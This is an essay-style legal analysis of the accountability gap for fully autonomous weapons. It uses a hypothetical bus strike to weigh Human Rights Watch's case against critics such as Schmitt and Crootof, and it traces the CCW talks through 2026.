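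The aircraft in the example can strike only once, but an army could launch many. Suppose it sends thirty over several regions on a Monday, and six destroy buses by Thursday. Until headquarters hears of one of these strikes, no commander has the kind of alarming information that the Yugoslav tribunal required. Even then nobody can recall the other aircraft, because contact ended an hour after launch. The same fault caused all six strikes, and on Docherty's analysis no commander is liable for any of them. A commander who launched the same model the following week would have a much weaker defence.

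The army could have shortened or avoided this period by requiring tests on civilian vehicles and giving commanders the results, which would have put them on notice before the first launch. The gap in this example is due as much to the army's choice not to find out about the errors as to the weapon's autonomy. Docherty's argument would better fit a weapon whose errors no reasonable test could reveal.

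### Suing the army or the manufacturer

A civil suit does not require criminal intent, so the families could claim that the army was reckless or negligent, and its failure to ask for tests would support that claim. Human Rights Watch still expects most of these suits to fail because they are slow and expensive, they require technical experts, and the government may say that the technology is a state secret.

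Docherty's legal analysis is mostly about the United States. She focuses there because American companies are among the leaders in the technology, and because she thinks victims who cannot win in a country so favorable to lawsuits are unlikely to win elsewhere. The second reason does not necessarily hold, since a country with fewer lawsuits may still give its armed forces less immunity. Human Rights Watch discusses other countries only briefly. It notes, for example, that the British Supreme Court let families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue the government, but left the government immune for high-level policy and for decisions made in the heat of battle.

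Suppose the army that launched the aircraft is American. The US government is immune from civil suits unless it waives its immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act waives it for many claims, but not for those that involve policy choices, wartime combat or events in a foreign country. All three exceptions could apply to the bus. The Human Rights Watch report cites Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner that the warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The combat exception barred the passengers' heirs from suing the United States, and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon was immune as well.

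But people aboard the Vincennes decided to fire, so the case shows that victims of a human decision can also be left without a remedy in court. Governments would keep this immunity even if a person approved every shot. Requiring human control would therefore not close this part of the gap, and legislators would have to change the law on suing governments.

Manufacturers are also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not conceal a known danger. Human Rights Watch notes that this defence does not cover a standard design that the military buys off the shelf. The bus weapon may be such a design, since the army did not ask for tests, but the combat exception would probably still block a claim.

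Without these immunities, the families would have to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect is a failure to meet the design specification. Courts can infer one when a car's brakes fail, because properly made brakes do not. Human Rights Watch argues that courts cannot infer one from a civilian death, since the law of war permits some incidental deaths and a weapon may kill civilians while working as designed. Docherty adds that courts appear never to have applied the doctrine to faulty software. The bus weapon worked as designed, so a claim of this kind would fail.

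A claim that the design was defective is more likely to succeed. The families would need to show that the design posed a foreseeable and unreasonable risk that a reasonable alternative could have reduced. Some courts ask what ordinary consumers expect, but American courts have found even cruise control too complicated for that test. Others weigh risks against benefits and consider alternative designs and warnings. Human Rights Watch doubts that this second test would help, because there would be few similar weapons to compare and a specific warning may be of little use for an unpredictable machine. In this case, however, a warning that the sensor might match a school bus would have been specific and very useful. Docherty's other point is harder to answer. Courts might decide that the proper defendant is the sophisticated military buyer, which is immune, and not the company that followed its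 instructions.

A no-fault scheme would avoid these problems. The families would have to prove only that the weapon had harmed them, and the government would pay, as some governments do for vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this, and objects that nobody is blamed or deterred when a government pays without a finding of fault. It makes a similar point about the voluntary payments that armed forces sometimes give civilian victims while denying legal fault. The families might prefer a reliable payment to a lawsuit they would lose, but they would not learn from it who had decided to launch the weapon or why nobody had tested it.

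### From the gap to a ban

Human Rights Watch treated the accountability gap as one of several reasons to ban fully autonomous weapons. It rejected proposals to allow them in limited circumstances. Supporters of cluster munitions had argued that armies could lawfully fire them at military targets in empty desert, but even generally responsible armed forces used them widely in populated areas. Docherty expected armies to stretch limits on autonomous weapons in the same way.

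A fully autonomous weapon is by definition one without meaningful human control, so banning such weapons amounts to requiring control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, an April 2016 memorandum to CCW delegates, made this connection explicit. It kept the demand for a ban and argued that mandatory control would close the accountability gap. The commander would choose when to fire, so she could be directly liable. She would also understand how the weapon reached its decisions and be able to prevent unlawful attacks. If the law required control, she could be criminally liable for using a weapon without it, even if no unlawful harm resulted.

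The last proposal would make the greatest difference to the four-day search. A prosecutor would need to show only that the commander had launched a weapon she could not meaningfully control, not that she meant to hit a bus. States would have to create this offence and define control precisely enough for a criminal court. They could also criminalise reckless launches without adopting the phrase "meaningful human control".

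Human Rights Watch went too far when it wrote that control would "ensure" that someone could be punished. In the five-minute search of a single road, the commander had a live picture and could call the weapon off. If she overlooked the bus, she did not intend to kill anyone in it, and she would escape conviction under the 2015 report's test of direct liability. Control makes it easier to identify the person at fault and to show what she could have done, but it does not make carelessness a war crime.

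The 2015 concession about states still holds, although Human Rights Watch complicated it in the memorandum by comparing meaningful human control to the "effective control" that makes a state responsible for private groups. In the leading case on effective control, the International Court of Justice found that the United States did not have enough control over the Nicaraguan contras to be responsible for their unlawful acts. But the commander in the bus example is an officer of the state's own army, and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do without having to meet the effective control test.

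### The argument since 2025

Human Rights Watch has kept the argument but changed the treaty it proposes. *Mind the Gap* called only for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. By 2021, *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, was proposing a treaty that would cover all weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor inputs, with a general duty of human control as well as prohibitions. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) similarly supports banning weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and regulating the rest.

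In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch argues that the accountability gap violates the right to a remedy, and extends the argument to policing. In discussing command responsibility, it now emphasises that operators cannot foresee, prevent or punish the machine's actions, and leaves out the objection that a machine cannot commit the underlying crime. It adds that operators cannot trace how a deep-learning system reached a decision, and so cannot predict or prevent harmful results.

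This makes the argument stronger for some weapons than for others. The heat signature in the bus example is easy to understand, and a few days of testing would have shown what it matched. If the aircraft had used a neural network trained on images, testers might still have discovered that it attacked buses, but they might not have known why or in what conditions it would do so again. A commander's claim that she could not have foreseen the strike would then be more believable.

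Human Rights Watch (2025) reported in May that Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the states that had raised concerns at the UN about the accountability gap.

In the CCW negotiations, Human Rights Watch has concentrated on what a treaty should require before an attack. In January 2026 it asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, but said it would also accept the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In September Docherty delivered its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which urged states to keep draft provisions on a responsible chain of command, limits on time and area, and the ability to deactivate a weapon. The four-day search would have been hard to reconcile with these provisions, since the commander could not deactivate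 the aircraft after the first hour. Docherty was willing to leave the ban on weapons that target people for later negotiations.

The states adopted a final text that month. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the text did not reflect all the progress the states had made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Days before the CCW's Review Conference in November, the organization warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act there would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

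## The claim that existing law already assigns responsibility, and the replies

Critics of the accountability argument start from a premise Moyes shares, that the law of war binds people and not machines. Human Rights Watch feared that no individual would be held accountable for a fully autonomous weapon. The critics reply that someone will always be accountable, because a person always decides to use the weapon.

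### Answering for the launch

Michael Schmitt (2013), an American scholar of the law of war, replied to *Losing Humanity* three months after it appeared. He thought it very reasonable to ask whom to hold responsible, but thought Human Rights Watch's answer rested on a false premise. He argued that even if no human controls a particular engagement, a human has decided how to program the weapon, and anyone who programs it to do things that amount to war crimes is accountable for them. A superior is also accountable if they knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing to stop the weapon's use, or if they found out afterwards and took no action against those involved.

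Schmitt hopes that such programming is improbable. He thinks it much more likely that an operator will send a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where the two are mixed. In his view, that operator has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and a commander who ordered the attack, or who knew it was coming and failed to stop it, is also guilty.

Human Rights Watch later objected that command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime, which a machine cannot do. Schmitt's version avoids this objection because it treats the programmer and the operator as the subordinates, but it applies only if one of them has committed a crime.

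The four-day search looks very like Schmitt's example. The sensor cannot tell a school bus from an armoured vehicle, and the region contains villages and a town. On Schmitt's account, the commander committed a crime when she launched the aircraft, whatever it went on to hit. A prosecutor would find this harder to prove than Schmitt suggests. Under Additional Protocol I, an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker acts wilfully and knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm, and the Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime. The commander knew that people lived in the region, but not that buses matched the signature. Schmitt does not discuss what his operator must have known to be guilty, and much of the argument in *Mind the Gap* depends on that point.

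Schmitt's argument is stronger when applied to the precautions that Additional Protocol I requires before an attack. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Schmitt takes this to mean that an army must supplement the weapon's own sensors with others if they would improve identification and it can spare them. For instance, it might send an uncrewed aircraft to find the enemy before launching the weapon. In the five-minute search the army had a surveillance drone over the road, but in the four-day search nobody looked first. Schmitt also thinks the law forbids an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would be expected to harm fewer civilians without reducing the military effect or putting its operator at significant risk. If a remotely piloted aircraft could have hunted the armoured vehicles equally well, the four-day search was probably unlawful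 for that reason too.

A commander who neglects these precautions breaks the law of war, but she does not necessarily commit a war crime. Lawyers also have to judge her by what she could know. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that the law of armed conflict requires only that a weapon's use be lawful "given what is known at the time it is deployed". This standard sensibly protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it may also protect a commander who asked no questions, unless courts decide that the duty to verify a target includes finding out what the sensor will match.

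The US Department of Defense tried to address this ignorance in its November 2012 directive. Schmitt cites the directive as evidence that the United States accepts his premise, because the directive required everyone who authorised, directed or operated these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. It also required officials to assess a weapon under realistic conditions before fielding it, and to train commanders in its capabilities and limits. By default, autonomous weapons could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, and only against equipment. A weapon that did more needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding.

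If the army in the bus example had been American and had followed these rules, either somebody would have discovered that the sensor matched buses, or a few senior officials would have had to explain why nobody had checked. This is good evidence for the critics' view that an army can make responsibility traceable without a treaty. But the directive is one government's policy, which that government can change or waive.

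Moyes would not dispute most of this. He and Roff also start with the person who used the weapon, and they would keep and refine the existing doctrines. His objection is that a promise to "comply with the law" does little to constrain states while they can stretch the meaning of "attack". Every precaution on Schmitt's list applies to an attack, so if an army treats the four-day search as one attack, the commander might verify on the first day that there are armoured vehicles somewhere in the region and consider her duty done. Schmitt could answer that the treaty requires her to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and that she cannot verify a vehicle that nobody has found yet. Moyes would presumably welcome that reading, but he wants states to adopt it as a rule rather than leave it to each army's legal advisers.

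Schmitt's argument would also be harder to apply if there were no single launch. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which is about definitions rather than accountability, the legal scholar Aurel Sari describes networks in which one sensor detects a possible target, another component validates it and a third attacks it. He adds that the components may exchange roles as circumstances change. Suppose one unit's drone detects the bus, software at headquarters classifies it as an armoured vehicle, and another unit's missile battery fires automatically. Three officers each switched on part of the system, but none of them decided to attack anything on that road. Schmitt does say that everyone who takes part in an attack must obey the law, whatever the commander has decided, so an inquiry could examine all three officers, but it might find that each had reasonably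 relied on the other two.

### Deaths for which nobody is guilty

In *War torts*, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) agrees with Human Rights Watch that autonomous weapons can seriously violate the law of war without any human having acted intentionally or recklessly, a point Schmitt passes over. She thinks such violations are inevitable. War crimes require wilful conduct, so a prosecutor has to prove intent or recklessness, depending on the violation. Crootof writes that where there was neither, no one can or should be held criminally liable. Human Rights Watch regards this as a failure of criminal law, but she thinks the law is working properly.

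On this view, the gap predates autonomous weapons, since a pilot's honest mistake is not a war crime. Schmitt points out that the law of war requires an attacker to be reasonable, not perfect. Charles Dunlap, a former US Air Force lawyer, makes a similar argument in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, replying to the complaint in *Mind the Gap* that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability" for people involved in using these weapons. He concedes that nobody can guarantee accountability, but maintains that there are enough legal tools to impose it when appropriate, and that autonomous weapons are not exempt from the rules for other weapons.

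Dunlap is right that a guarantee is too high a standard, since the Vincennes case shows that human decisions do not always meet it either. A more useful question is whether autonomy would make guilty people harder to find than they are now. The critics' comparison with human decisions supports their case less on that question.

Suppose an army's pilots destroy ten buses by mistake in a year, and investigators find that two of the pilots fired without looking at their screens. A prosecutor could charge those two. If the army gives the same missions to pilotless aircraft with heat sensors, and these also destroy ten buses, any recklessness must lie in the decisions to buy and launch the aircraft or in the failure to test them, all of which are further from the deaths. The law has not changed, but fewer people will be held responsible under it unless prosecutors are willing to pursue those earlier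 decisions.

The critics can answer that the number of buses destroyed would also change. Schmitt argues that some autonomous weapons may have better sensors than crewed systems, or carry non-lethal arms that crewed systems lack, so a complete ban could put more civilians at risk. If the new aircraft destroyed four buses instead of ten, many people would think sparing six buses mattered more than two possible trials. Human Rights Watch would have to argue that the improvement would not last because armies without fear of punishment become careless, a prediction about how armies behave that legal interpretation cannot settle.

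These writers also doubt that a ban is the right remedy. Dunlap would rather develop norms to control the weapons. Geoffrey Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, treats "taking the man out of the loop" as inevitable and as something to manage. Schmitt thought it arguably irresponsible to prohibit the weapons so early in their development, and found little precedent for banning a weapon before anyone had fielded it. These objections don't apply to a rule that limits how armies use the weapons, which is closer to what Moyes now proposes.

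### Liability without a war crime

A commander's state may be responsible even if no court convicts her. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss these weapons, affirmed in 2022 that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that involve autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had conceded this in 2015.

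A claim against the state does not generally require proof of the commander's intent, but the families' government would have to show that the strike broke the law. The deaths alone would not be enough. The government could argue that nobody had verified the target in the four-day search, or that the commander in the five-minute search had the means to see the bus and did not use them properly. Either claim looks easier to prove than a war crime.

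An army can also hold individuals to account without a criminal trial. It can open an inquiry, dismiss an officer or withdraw a weapon, and it does not have to prove that anyone meant to kill civilians. This suits the bus strike fairly well, since the commander, the officials who bought the weapon and the engineers who failed to test it each contributed to it. No war crimes court would try the official who accepted an untested sensor, but an inquiry might end that official's career. The weakness is that the army would be investigating itself and might keep the findings secret.

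Crootof proposes making states liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must compensate the victim, and a war tort would be a serious violation of the law of war, whether or not anyone had committed a crime. In the bus case, the families could claim compensation from the state without having to find out what the commander was thinking. An army that expected to pay for every such strike would also have a financial reason to test a sensor on civilian vehicles before buying it.

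Human Rights Watch doubts that compensation without a finding of fault deters anyone or assigns blame. Its doubt about deterrence seems too strong, because governments do respond to costs, though a rich state might treat compensation as part of the weapon's price. Government immunity is a greater obstacle. Families cannot collect unless states agree to let a court or commission hear their claims, and the states most likely to use autonomous weapons have the least reason to agree.

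Legislators could also make it a crime to deploy a weapon recklessly. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander had consciously taken an unreasonable risk. She probably did so in the four-day search, since she knew that people lived in the region and was aware that she did not know what the sensor would match. In the five-minute search, the new offence would cover her only if she had seen the bus and launched anyway.

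Campaigners and critics agree more on this point than their conclusions suggest. Like the critics, Human Rights Watch in 2012 and Roff and Moyes in 2016 saw recklessness as a ground for holding commanders liable. Moyes would also limit the area and duration of a weapon's operation, because prosecution comes too late to protect the victims.

Neither compensation nor a recklessness offence would make any individual guilty in the hardest case. This would be one in which the army had tested the sensor thoroughly, the commander had understood the results, and the weapon still attacked the bus because of an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. Crootof would say that nobody deserves punishment. Human Rights Watch would object that this treats the children's deaths as an accident. But if everyone took proper care, "accident" may be the right word, unless it was wrong to use such an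 unpredictable weapon in the first place. If it was wrong, the people who chose to use it are to blame for that choice.

### What states have accepted

States have repeatedly affirmed that people remain responsible, but have not agreed on what should follow. Esther Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, notes that the GGE affirmed accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapons system in its guiding principles, which CCW states adopted in 2019. The states also agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Reed nevertheless sees difficulties at every stage of a weapon's life and calls for a mechanism for assigning accountability.

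The GGE on LAWS went into more detail in its draft *Rolling text* (2025), whose 18 December version devotes one of its five parts to responsibility. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about the weapons. States must ensure individual accountability, in line with their existing obligations, and must have effective internal procedures to investigate incidents that may involve violations. They should also provide understandable controls, written guidance, and training in what a weapon can and cannot do. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's recognition that states cannot transfer responsibility to machines, a point Schmitt could have endorsed just as easily.

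Under this draft, the army that destroyed the bus would have had to investigate. But the draft uses "should" for the measures that would have prevented the strike: testing weapons in realistic simulations and limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. An aircraft that destroyed itself on the fourth day would have met the recommendation on deactivation, which allows self-destruction as an alternative. The draft does prohibit using a weapon whose effects "in attack" cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires, but it does not define an attack, so Moyes's objection applies to it too. It also creates no new crime and gives victims no right to compensation.

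Negotiators kept changing the text until 4 September 2026, when the GGE adopted its final report by consensus. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* includes an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, at which the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the agreed elements still included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, but wanted states to negotiate a protocol from what remained.

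Russia's delegate welcomed the report and rejected new restrictions. He said international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence. He also said that human control helps ensure compliance, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. The United States also opposes a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is enough. Britain praised the consensus and asked for a new mandate within the CCW, but did not call for treaty negotiations.

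The critics' legal argument gives only limited support to the Russian position. Even if commanders are responsible under existing law for how they use these weapons, it does not follow that each government should decide for itself how much its commanders must know or how long a weapon may search. An agreed limit would make it easier to show that a commander had broken the law, which should appeal to anyone who believes the law already holds commanders responsible.

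The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, gave 20 November as its closing date, but delegates were still negotiating on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The CCW works by consensus, so any state could block the proposal. The Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that the states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.
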